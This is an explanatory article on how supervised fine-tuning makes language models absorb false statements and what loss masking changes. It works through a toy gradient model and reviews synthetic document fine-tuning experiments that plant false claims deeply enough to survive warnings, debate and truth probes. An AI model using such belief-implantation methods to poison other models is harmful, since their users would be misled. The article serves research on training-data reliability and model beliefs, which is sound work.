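# How language models learn false statements in supervised fine-tuning, and what masking the loss changes

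## Fine-tuning, attributed statements and the loss mask

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing language model further on chosen example texts. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into a chat assistant, teach a model to operate software, or give it knowledge of a new subject. The example texts often contain false statements attributed to someone. A character in a story may get a date wrong, a user may insist on something untrue, a newspaper may quote a politician's false claim, or another AI system may report a result it never obtained. A human reader can usually recognize that someone made a claim without accepting it as true. It is an open question whether a language model does the same after training on such text, because the training procedure only adjusts the model to predict the text better and has no step that separates true statements from false ones.

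### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of common words, pieces of rarer words, digits and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, if the model gave probability p to the token that comes next in the example text, the penalty, or loss, is −log p. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 at p = 1, about 0.69 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.01. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used training tool, also describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as minimising the negative log-likelihood of a target sequence, given an input sequence.

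The trainer need not count every token. A loss mask assigns each token a 0 or a 1, and the loss becomes

$$L = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \,\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position t, $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually appears, and $m_t$ is the mask value at that position. The top of the fraction adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens with mask value 1, and the bottom counts those tokens, so L is the average penalty per counted token. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), an account of building a small language model for Luganda, gives the formula in nearly this form. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an earlier study of instruction tuning on open datasets, uses the same 0-or-1 factor but leaves out the division. The difference is minor but can matter when comparing runs, because with the division,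 masking half the tokens doubles the weight of each remaining token.

Setting $m_t = 0$ removes the token as a target, so the loss no longer depends on how well the model predicts it. But the token stays in the text, and the model predicts every later token from a context that includes it, so masking a sentence is a weaker intervention than deleting it. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) state in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study of what models memorise during SFT, that masked input still affects both the model's predictions and the updates to its weights. The gradient, which is used to update the weights, also runs back through the processing of the masked tokens.

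### One record under three masks

A two-sentence record is enough to show the choices:

> Mara says the bridge opened in 1990. The bridge opened in 1974.

The first sentence is an attributed statement, meaning that the text presents it as something an agent, here Mara, says or believes. The second is a world-side statement, a claim about the world that the text does not attribute to anyone. If the bridge did open in 1974, Mara is wrong, but the first sentence as a whole may still be true because it only reports what she says. Only the clause after "says" is false. The two sentences therefore do not contradict each other, and a model that learned the record properly could give the correct year and also identify Mara's mistake.

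If each word, year and full stop counts as one token, the attributed part has eight tokens and the world-side part has six. Real tokenisers may split the years into smaller pieces.

| Loss on | Mask for "Mara says the bridge opened in 1990." | Mask for "The bridge opened in 1974." | Tokens counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 14 |
| world-side part only | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 6 |
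| attributed part only | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 8 |

When the loss covers the whole text, the model learns to produce "1990" after "Mara says the bridge opened in", and "1974" after the whole first sentence plus "The bridge opened in". When the loss covers only the world-side part, the model is not trained to produce "1990", but it is trained to predict the correct year, "1974", with the incorrect "1990" shortly before it in the context.

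The mask that counts only the attributed part behaves differently because of the order of the sentences. The model predicts from left to right, and the six masked tokens come last, so they don't affect any prediction that counts toward the loss. Deleting them would leave the training unchanged. If the sentences are reversed ("The bridge opened in 1974. Mara says the bridge opened in 1990."), the same mask leaves the correct year in the context while the model learns to predict Mara's wrong one. A description of a masking experiment therefore needs to include the order of the text.

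A finer mask could cover only "the bridge opened in 1990" and keep "Mara says" as a target, or it could cover only the token "1990", which carries nearly all of the false information. The model would still learn that Mara talks about the bridge, without being trained to produce her date.

### Which tokens people usually train on

In practice hardly anyone chooses a mask by asking which statements are true. The usual conventions go by who wrote the tokens.

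When a model is trained on documents, the loss covers every token, but for chats it covers only the assistant's replies, and the system message (standing instructions to the model) and the user's messages serve as context. *Pearl-Chat* used both methods, training for 3,000 steps on every token of a text corpus and then for 1,000 steps on conversations in which only the assistant's tokens and the end-of-text marker counted toward the loss. The stated reason for the masking was to keep the model from using capacity to predict user prompts. *How Far Can Camels Go?* had already masked everything but the assistant's turns in 2023. Masking now takes only one setting, since Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an option for training on assistant messages only. Hugging Face provides another option that restores the loss on the full sequence.

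An agent here is a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a database. Its transcripts are longer, and they mix the model's reasoning and tool calls with the tools' responses. Su, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ACC*, describe the standard practice as training on the reasoning and actions and masking every tool response. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) does this with 30,395 demonstrations of tool use, leaving the tool outputs in the context. The clearest reason for masking is in Verma's handbook for practitioners, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), which says that a model trained to predict tool outputs learns to invent them instead of calling the tool and reading the answer. Su and colleagues also see a drawback, because the loss at each turn mostly rewards choosing the next action and so gives the model little practice at combining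 evidence scattered over many tool responses.

Under these conventions, whether Mara's claim counts toward the loss depends on where it appears. In a newspaper article, it counts in full. If Mara types the claim into a chat as the user, it gets mask value 0, and an assistant reply that gives 1974 gets mask value 1, which matches the world-side mask from the table. But if the assistant's reply begins "You say the bridge opened in 1990", the wrong year counts toward the loss. The same happens when an agent finds the claim on a web page (masked) and then repeats it in its own summary (trained). Standard chat and agent masks therefore keep some attributed falsehoods out of the loss, but only incidentally, because they mask text according to who produced it.

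A mask can also depend on content. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) trains a model to append a verdict, "Yes" or "No", to its own answers. For positive examples, the loss is computed on the whole response. For negative examples, the mask excludes everything except the closing "No". The rejected answer stays in the context, so the model learns to reject it without learning to produce it. This is similar in form to masking Mara's sentence and training on the correction.

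Masks can also fail without anyone noticing. Verma reports that the chat template of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model family, lacks the markers that Hugging Face's software uses to find the assistant's tokens. Switching on assistant-only loss then produces either an error or a mask of all zeros. If the mask is all zeros, training continues, sometimes with a plausible-looking loss curve, but the model learns nothing. The formula in *Pearl-Chat* replaces a zero denominator with 1, which prevents a crash but would give an empty mask a loss of exactly zero. Verma recommends checking before training that the mask adds up to more than zero and that every tool result has only zeros.

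*MathShikkha* (2026), a study of mathematical training in Bangla, compares two kinds of training answer and uses the same mask for both, since changing the mask would confound the effect of the answers. An experiment to isolate the effect of the mask has to keep the text fixed and change only the mask.

### A claim in the prompt and a claim in the weights

Mara's claim can reach a model by two routes. Somebody can put the record into the prompt and ask a question about it, or somebody can train the model on the record and ask the question later, with no record in sight. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, set the two side by side formally. Data in the prompt live in a temporary state that the model computes afresh each time it runs, while its weights stay as they were. Data from fine-tuning become part of the weights. Chlon and Huang measure both in the same unit, the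 bits saved in predicting an answer:

$$\text{gain} = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{answer after reading or training})}{p(\text{answer before})}$$

Suppose a model at first gives "1990" a probability of 1/64 as the bridge's opening year. If the probability rises to 1/2, the gain is 5 bits, whether the rise came from a prompt or from training. The gain measures only how much the probability rose, not whether 1990 is correct.

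When the record of an attributed statement is in a model's prompt, the model can refer back to the words "Mara says" as it answers. After training on the record, a model asked when the bridge opened has to answer from its weights, and it may have stored the link between the bridge and 1990 more firmly than the link between that claim and Mara. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) reports that the same information can also generalise differently depending on whether it is supplied in the prompt or through fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on a relation can fail on its simple reversal. For example, it might learn that the bridge opened in 1974 but fail to name the bridge when asked what opened that year. So if a model handles Mara's claim well in a prompt, that is weak evidence about what training on the claim would do.

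Some methods combine the routes. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put a claim into a tagged block at the start of each training example and follow it with a document written as though the claim were true. They mask the block, so only the document contributes to the loss. After training, they put a claim that was absent from training in the same block and test whether the model treats it as part of its existing knowledge. The model never learns to produce the block, but if the method works, it learns to use whatever the block contains.

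### Synthetic documents and LoRA

Much of the evidence on false statements in training comes from synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), a method for planting a chosen claim in a model. Researchers have another language model write thousands of varied documents (news articles, textbook passages, academic papers) that take the claim for granted, then fine-tune the target model on them as if they were ordinary text. In *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the writing model starts from a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, drafts the documents and then revises them. The fine-tuning set combines 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document opens with a special tag, and the loss mask covers only this tag.

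The tag and the web pages are there to limit salience, a model's readiness to bring up a trained topic when nobody asked about it. Researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wanted more salience, so they dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages too, as they explain in *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. Salience is separate from belief. In this field, saying that a model believes a claim means that it answers, reasons and acts as if the claim were true. A model may believe that the bridge opened in 1990 and seldom mention it, or it may mention that date constantly, but only as Mara's mistake.

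An SDF corpus for Mara's date would contain guidebooks and council minutes that give 1990 as the opening year and mention neither Mara nor 1974. Plain SDF therefore tests unattributed falsehoods. The experiments closest to the Mara record add a speaker, a warning label or a correction to such documents.

Both Slocum and colleagues and the Apollo researchers fine-tune with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are long and thin. Apollo used a rank (the narrow dimension of B and A) of 32, which gives a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix 262,144 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. LoRA limits which numbers can change during training and is a separate choice from the loss mask, which determines which tokens the model is trained to predict.

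### Three questions

The first question, absorption, is whether a model trained on text in which Mara says the bridge opened in 1990 gives 1990 as its own answer when someone simply asks for the year. The second, counteraction, is whether the model still adopts Mara's date if the training data also state, in the same record or elsewhere, that the bridge opened in 1974, or whether it learns both years and has no reliable way to choose between them. The third is whether the model still learns Mara's date, and whether it still learns that the date is hers, when the trainer leaves her sentence out of the loss but keeps it in the input.

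## What the training objective predicts

Training on "Mara says the bridge opened in 1990" rewards a model for predicting Mara's words, whether or not the model would give 1990 if asked when the bridge opened. This objective and the rule for updating the weights imply a fair amount about absorption, counteraction and masking, though some of these predictions depend on guesses about how a model stores facts.

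The loss scores each prediction in its own context, so a model can put all its probability on "1990" in Mara's sentence and on "1974" in the unattributed one without penalty. Such a model distinguishes Mara's claim from the fact, and if training always produced one, attributed falsehoods would be harmless.

Without the correction, the data contain only Mara's sentence. The separating model still fits them perfectly, but so does a model that has come to treat 1990 as the real date and Mara as someone who knows it. Both models have the same loss, as do any number of mixtures of them, so the starting weights and the update procedure determine which one training produces.

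Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, makes a similar point about documents labelled as fiction. A model can readily treat a document's content as made up when the document and its label are in the prompt, but fine-tuning on such documents tends not to produce this behavior. Penman tentatively suggests that the words that supply the label may be too small a share of the tokens.

### How learning one sentence changes another

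The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives a general formula for this kind of spillover. Take one small training step on a context $x_u$ whose correct next token is $y_u$, and watch the model's log-probabilities in some other context $x_o$. To a first approximation they change by

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. G is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the target token and 0 everywhere else. If the model already gives the target token a probability near 1, G is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing more from that token. K is the product of the gradients of the model's outputs in the two contexts, and it is large when changes to the same weights move both outputs. A adjusts for the requirement that probabilities add up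 to one.

Whether the model learns to give Mara's date as its own answer depends mostly on K. If K were zero between her sentence and the plain one, training on hers would not change the model's own answer. The thesis demonstrates the effect on handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the classifier also gives the label "4" a higher probability on an image of a 9, which looks similar, while its prediction for a 0 hardly changes. The two bridge contexts share every word except "Mara says", and a model probably uses much the same weights for both, so they are probably more like the 4 and the 9, though this is a guess about K rather than a measurement.

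In the digit experiment, the spillover fades near the end of training, but the training set there includes nines with their own labels, which can undo it. When the data contain Mara's sentence and no correction, there are no examples to undo the spillover.

### A toy model with two numbers

The argument is easier to follow with figures. The toy model below is an illustration, and none of its numbers comes from a real language model. Suppose only two years are possible, 1990 and 1974, and describe the model's preference by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p(1990)/p(1974). Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.50 for 1990. Log-odds of 2 mean 0.88, and −2 means 0.12. The toy has two adjustable numbers, both starting at 0:

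$$\text{log-odds in world-side text} = w \qquad\qquad \text{log-odds in Mara's speech} = w + a$$

So w represents what the model treats as true, which also affects its predictions of what people will say, and a represents whatever is specific to Mara.

In case 1, the trainer uses Mara's statement alone and stops when its log-odds reach 2. The loss is −log σ(w + a), where σ converts log-odds into a probability, and its slope is the same for both numbers:

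$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -\bigl(1 - \sigma(w + a)\bigr)$$

Every step therefore moves w and a by the same amount. When their sum reaches 2, each equals 1, and the probability of the falsehood in world-side text has risen from 0.50 to 0.73, even though no training sentence directly asserted that the bridge opened in 1990.

The separating solution, w = 0 and a = 2, would have fitted her sentence just as well, but gradient descent starting from zero doesn't reach it. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes that when a least-squares problem has many perfect solutions, gradient descent converges to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Here the squared norm is 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for (0, 2). The paper also warns that a different algorithm can converge to a different solution, and it deals with linear models, so an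 even split shouldn't be expected inside a real transformer.

Case 2 adds world-side text that states the truth. Training now brings the log-odds of the falsehood to 2 in Mara's speech and −2 in world-side text, and only w = −2 and a = 4 produce both values. The probability of the falsehood in the model's own voice drops to 0.12, while the model still predicts what Mara says.

In case 3, the trainer masks Mara's words and adds nothing. No prediction counts toward the loss, so neither number changes and the probability stays at 0.50.

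In case 4, we mask the loss on Mara's words and train the model on the truth. The weight w goes to −2, but a stays at 0 because only training on Mara's words could change it. The model gives the right year, and it now predicts that Mara will too.

| Case | Training | w | a | P(1990), world-side text | P(1990), Mara's speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | none | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Mara's statement | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
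| 2 | Mara's statement and the truth | −2 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | Mara's statement, masked | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Mara's statement, masked, and the truth | −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Anyone who asks only when the bridge opened will see no difference between cases 2 and 4.

The table gives only the end points of training, and the model's predictions can first move in the wrong direction. In case 2, with one correction for each statement by Mara, the two pulls on w cancel exactly at the first step and only a changes. With nine of her statements for each correction, w rises at first, so the model moves towards 1990 before the corrections bring it back. With nine corrections for each of her statements, the model first expects Mara to say 1974 and learns her mistake later. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes the same kind of detour in a small network trained on data that includes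 some wrongly labelled examples. The prediction for such an example first moves towards the label that similar examples suggest. As the network learns those similar examples, the gaps between its predictions and their labels shrink, and the prediction for the wrongly labelled example then moves towards its own label.

### What makes the leak larger or smaller

The even split in case 1 comes from treating "the bridge" and "Mara is speaking" as equally strong signals. If the signal for Mara instead has strength c, the log-odds in her speech are w + ca. Each training step then changes a by c times as much as w, and each unit of a adds c to the log-odds, so w accounts for 1/(1 + c²) of the log-odds learned in her speech. At c = 3, w ends at 0.2 and the probability of the falsehood at 0.55. At c = 1/3, w ends at 1.8 and the probability at 0.86, nearly as high as if the text had stated the falsehood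 outright. This fits Penman's guess about the small share of label tokens, since a disclaimer at the top of a long document may be a faint signal by the time the model reaches the false sentence, in which case most of the learning goes into the claim.

Prior knowledge only partly protects the model from learning a false statement. Suppose the toy model starts out fairly sure of 1974, with w = −3 and a probability of 0.05 for 1990. Training then has to raise the logit of Mara's statement from −3 to 2, and the even split gives w half of that increase. w ends at −0.5, which is a probability of 0.38 for 1990. The model still prefers the truth, but with much less confidence, and the more surprising her claim was, the further w has to move.

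Correcting one fact does nothing to prevent an error about another. Suppose the data also contain "Mara says the mill closed in 1931", which is false, and no sentence gives the real year. The mill has its own w and a, both at 0, and the correction about the bridge changes neither. Training on Mara's sentence raises the mill's w to 1 and the probability of the falsehood to 0.73, exactly as in case 1.

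The exception would be a model that had learned that Mara's dates in general are no guide to the real ones. A feature encoding this would have to make "Mara is speaking" a strong signal, in effect raising c, so that training on her new claims changes the part of the model that concerns her. It couldn't work by raising the probability of the false year whenever she speaks, because the model has no information about which year is false for the mill. Whether fine-tuning ever builds such a feature is an empirical question, which *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) studied using definitions from reliable and unreliable sources.

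### Masked text still shapes the weights

Case 3 is simpler than a real record, in which some later token usually counts toward the loss. The masked text then affects training through attention. A transformer computes a query, a key and a value at every position. A later position compares its query with the earlier keys and takes in a weighted mix of the earlier values. When the model predicts "1974" with Mara's masked "1990" earlier in the context, the gradient from the loss at "1974" passes back through the key and value at "1990" and changes the weights that produced them.

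Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EKLAV*, describe the same route in a training method that keeps a larger model's reasoning in the input but computes the loss only on the final answer. *Autoregressive Image Generation with Randomized Parallel Decoding* (2025) derives the limits of this route in an image model. In the last layer, a position without a loss gets no gradient through its own query, and in earlier layers its query gets gradient only indirectly, through the keys and values of later layers. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, conclude that training shapes the internal state at a masked token only as far as that state helps predict the tokens that count toward the loss.

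For the Mara record, the model therefore learns how to treat her claim. It can learn not to repeat the year she gives if a correction always follows, or to trust her claims if the text that follows always agrees with her. Neither directly trains the model to produce "1990" after "The bridge opened in", but a changed representation of the bridge might still affect its answers, and reasoning alone can't rule that out.

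Masked tokens can also affect a model's behavior considerably. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares two 120-billion-parameter models trained on the same corpus, which contained an invented marker token throughout. One run masked the marker, so the model learned to respond to it without learning to write it, and the other included it in the loss. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, the model from the masked run behaved much more safely. The paper says the mechanism remains poorly understood, and the result doesn't carry over to Mara's date because the marker isn't a claim about the world.

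### Unmasked text can carry the falsehood

A mask covers the tokens that somebody marked, and a false claim often has consequences elsewhere in the text:

> Mara says the bridge opened in 1990. In 2000 the town celebrated its tenth anniversary.

Masking a quotation from Mara does little good if the narrator accepts what she said in the next sentence, because that sentence still counts toward the loss. It names no speaker and makes sense only if Mara is right. In the toy model, a sentence of this kind trains only w. If it raises w all the way to 2, the falsehood ends with a probability of 0.88 in world-side text, compared with 0.73 when only Mara's statement counts toward the loss. Training on the narrator's sentence with the quotation masked could therefore leave the model worse off than training on the quotation alone.

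How much the model learns from the second sentence may depend on what is in its context when it predicts that sentence. If the context includes "1990", the model can get "tenth" by subtraction, without storing anything about the bridge. Singh and colleagues raise this problem for their own method, since a student model whose input includes the larger model's verdict may simply find the answer there. Schwarzschild and colleagues likewise found that models barely memorise a secret that the input already contains. So the worst case is probably an anniversary sentence in a separate document without Mara's statement, because the model then has to get the date from its weights.

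Wang and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this, using invented authors. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B, a small open model, on answers to questions about the authors' lives and books, masking only the tokens of the authors' names. They trained a second copy on the full answers. They then asked both copies the questions and had GPT-4o judge the replies.

| Model | Replies containing an author's name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
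|---|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| loss on the full answers | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |

(The untouched model produces so many names because it copies them from the questions.) The masked copy rarely wrote a name but still learned much of what the unmasked words conveyed about the person named. Wang and colleagues wanted this result because they were looking for a way to train on copyrighted material without reproducing it. But it also suggests that if someone masks only the token "1990" on a page that takes the date for granted, the model may still learn the date. However, the experiment masked names rather than claims, and none of its facts contradicted a truth the model had already learned.

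### What masking costs

In case 4, the model learns the bridge's real date and assumes that Mara knows it. If asked what year Mara gives, it would say 1974. This new error is about Mara instead of the bridge, and it matters if the model later has to report who claimed what.

Masking should do less harm when the prompt contains Mara's claim. Wang and colleagues' questions contained the authors' names, and the copy trained with those names masked could often answer the questions, so it had learned to recognise names that it seldom wrote. Similarly, a model that never trained to produce "1990" might still do well on "Mara says 1990. Is she right?" and fail on "What year does Mara give?" Masking the names also lowered factual accuracy, with the share of fully correct replies falling from 28.2% to 20.8%.

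As a compromise, a trainer could give the attributed words a loss weight between 0 and 1. Two studies of ordinary instruction data offer some support for this. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) found that, for training sets with short completions, prompt weights of 0.01 to 0.5 gave better results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, while weights near 1 did better on long answers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) tested five models on three datasets and also got its best results with a low-to-moderate prompt weight rather than zero. Both papers measured general performance, not false beliefs.

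The toy model suggests that a small weight on a false statement helps only when the training data also contains the correction. A weight of 0.1 on Mara's statement multiplies both slopes by 0.1, so *w* and *a* still rise together. The model learns what she says more slowly, but for the same amount learned, its own answers get worse by as much as before. When the data includes the correction, *w* falls to −2 whatever the weight, and *a* still climbs to 4 at a low weight if training goes on long enough.

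Masking can also change how strongly the correction counts. If the trainer averages the loss over only the counted tokens, masking Mara's sentence raises the weight of each token in the correction from 1/14 to 1/6, a factor of 2.3. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), which masks the tokens most likely to erode a model's safety training, divides by all tokens, which would keep the correction's tokens at 1/14. When the average covers only the counted tokens, a drop in the model's belief after masking may come from the removal of the falsehood from the loss or from the stronger correction. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales its steps, which cancels much of an increase that affects every record equally, but not a shift in weight from records with few masked tokens to records with many.

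### Which predictions experiments can test

Most of this reasoning turns into comparisons between copies of one model that differ in a single respect:

- Attribution should shrink the leak without ending it. One copy trains on the bare falsehood, another on the same falsehood in Mara's mouth, and a third on neither. The toy orders their world-side probabilities at 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50.
- A correction should fix the fact it covers. To find out whether the model has also learned something general about Mara, the data need some errors of hers that nobody corrects.
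- Masking should restore the model's earlier answer only if no counted text implies the falsehood. A further copy, with her sentence deleted instead of masked, would show how much the indirect gradient does.
- Masking should damage what the model knows about Mara, so the test has to ask for her date as well as the real one.
- With lopsided data, answers should change direction during training, which a single test at the end would miss.

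An experiment can test the order of the copies in the toy model, but the toy's figures are not predictions for a large model. The 0.73 depends on two numbers that start at zero and have equal influence, and nobody knows the corresponding quantities in a large model. If training on a bare falsehood changed a model's own answer, but training on the same falsehood attributed to Mara did not change it at all, the assumption of a shared w would be wrong, and K between the two bridge contexts would have to be close to zero.

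## Experiments that train models on false statements

In the simplest experiment, researchers train a model on text that states a falsehood directly, without attributing it to Mara or any other speaker. The loss includes nearly every token, and the text never corrects the falsehood. The researchers then test whether the model has adopted it. If models did not learn falsehoods stated this way, there would be little reason to expect them to learn Mara's.

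Slocum and colleagues ran this experiment with 24 false claims, which they sorted into four levels of plausibility. The levels depend partly on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training data end.

| Grade | Example of a planted claim | What the model knows against it |
|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | nothing, since the event is later than its data |
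| Before cutoff | Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | some news reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | technical knowledge, on a closer look |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | basic science or history |

Mara's date would probably belong in the same category as the golf claim, because nothing in basic knowledge rules out 1990 and only a few scattered texts would give the real year.

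In the main experiments, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model, on one claim at a time. One claim is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them contain roughly 20 million tokens about a single claim.

The researchers compared this training with two other ways of changing what a model says. The first was a system prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 prompts that argued for the claim as convincingly as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected weights so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly everything. The prompted model is the more useful comparison, because any change in its answers comes from the prompt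 alone.

### Three kinds of belief test

A model could answer "450°F" to a direct question because it had memorized one sentence, so Slocum and colleagues tested generality indirectly. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or a web page with a sample recipe, and checked which temperature it used. They also asked about heat safety in commercial bakeries without mentioning the claim, and asked for rough estimates of quantities that would be different if the claim were true. Their example is a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and so on how hot they run.

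Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer matched the planted claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers. A belief rate of 80% therefore means that 80% of the remaining answers matched the planted claim.

Robustness tests measure whether the model still treats the claim as true when it is challenged. In one, the system prompt warns the model that it was just fine-tuned on something false and tells it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model reads a passage that relies on the claim and has to identify what is false in it. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet debates the model, arguing against the claim over four turns.

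The remaining tests use the model's internal activations. The researchers trained a truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, using activations from the model's 35th layer. They applied it to the planted claim and to the true statement it replaced. The planted claim passed only if the probe classified it as true and the statement it replaced as false.

They also built a stricter, adversarial probe, using a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They added 20 facts they hadn't planted, then trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. This method searches for any single direction in the activations that separates planted falsehoods from truths. The planted true claims were included so that the probe wouldn't simply detect what the model had learned from synthetic documents.

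Most of the belief rates appear only in charts, but the pattern by grade is clear enough to put in words:

| Grade | Generality | Robustness | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | high, but high before training too | holds | classifies the claim as true | detects none |
| Before cutoff | high | holds | classifies the claim as true | misses 3 of 5 |
| Subtle | high | mostly holds | mostly classifies the claim as true | detects them |
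| Egregious | lower and uneven | often fails | fails for the most extreme claims | detects them |

The top row is weaker evidence than it looks. The after-cutoff claims denied surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. Before fine-tuning, the model already leaned toward saying these events hadn't happened. It also declined to answer open questions about them about half the time, compared with 20% after fine-tuning, and the rates exclude those refusals.

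The before-cutoff claims are better evidence because the model had already been trained on the truth. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. In the planted version, the amendment passed by 52% to 48%. In the published transcripts, the fine-tuned model repeated the false result after the warning about false training, and it missed the error when asked to find it in a passage. In the debate, it defended the result with details from the invented story. The prompted model returned to the true result once the system prompt included an instruction to doubt.

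Whether models showed belief in the egregious claims depended on how the researchers asked. The model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as the error when asked to critique a passage containing it. Either test alone would have given a misleading picture of the model.

Longer reasoning didn't consistently lower the belief rate. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, the model wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F. It changed its mind partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. They suggest that training for reasoning may give models little practice in questioning what they already believe, so a future model might do better.

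The fine-tuned models lost much of their belief in the false claim when a simulated web search in the prompt returned a full account of the truth. But the original model shifted towards the false claim by a similar amount when the search result supported it. Both shifts seem to reflect a general tendency to follow authoritative text in the prompt, so they are weak evidence of how deeply the training had instilled the claim.

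A hit from the adversarial probe doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats a planted claim as false, because a model can represent a claim as unusual and still treat it as true. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe is detecting this difference.

### How much text it takes

To find how many documents it takes to produce belief, Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, the subtle and before-cutoff claims had high belief rates on open and multiple-choice questions. Belief in the egregious claims kept rising beyond that, as did scores on a harder test in which the model reads full descriptions of the true world and the false world and has to choose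 between them.

A handful of records about Mara's bridge is far below this amount. This is only slightly reassuring about stray errors in a training set, because many of the claims in these experiments had to replace something the model had already learned, and it may have learned very little about an obscure bridge. An error that recurs across thousands of agent transcripts could also reach this amount by accident.

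Repetition can partly replace new documents. When the number of training steps was held fixed, models trained many times on a smaller set of documents believed the more plausible claims about as strongly as models trained once on the full set. For one of the egregious claims, however, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the belief rate on open questions from 80% to 50%.

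The variety of the documents has a separate effect. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts given to the model that wrote them. At the low end, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as the others on direct questions, but considerably worse on the tests of generality. Paraphrases are enough to make a model answer "450°F", but the model needs more varied text to use that temperature when it writes code for an oven. An attributed falsehood in ordinary data often recurs in nearly the same words, so it may be easier for a model to recite than to reason with, though this is a guess because the documents in this experiment asserted their claims outright.

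When the researchers revised a batch of poor documents, stating the claim more directly and contradicting it less helped far more than making the documents realistic. The apparent status of the people quoted made little difference.

### Predicting which claims take hold

The researchers assigned the four grades by their own judgement, so they also looked for a measure of plausibility from the model itself. They first asked the original model to rate each claim from 1 (inconceivable) to 10 (true), but these ratings predicted the results only weakly. They got better predictions from the probability that the original model gave to the false claim when it had to choose between the claim and the truth in multiple-choice questions. This probability explained nearly 60% of the variation across the 24 claims on most of the tests.

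The toy model behaves in a similar way, since at a fixed dose a claim that starts with lower log-odds also ends lower.

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, to believe six false claims. The larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models generalise better from a given amount of fine-tuning data, which would apply to false data as much as to true data.

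### Belief or pretence

A model given a false statement only in its system prompt passes the tests of generality and the standard truth probe on most claims. If those tests don't distinguish the prompted model from the fine-tuned one, they can't establish that fine-tuning produced belief.

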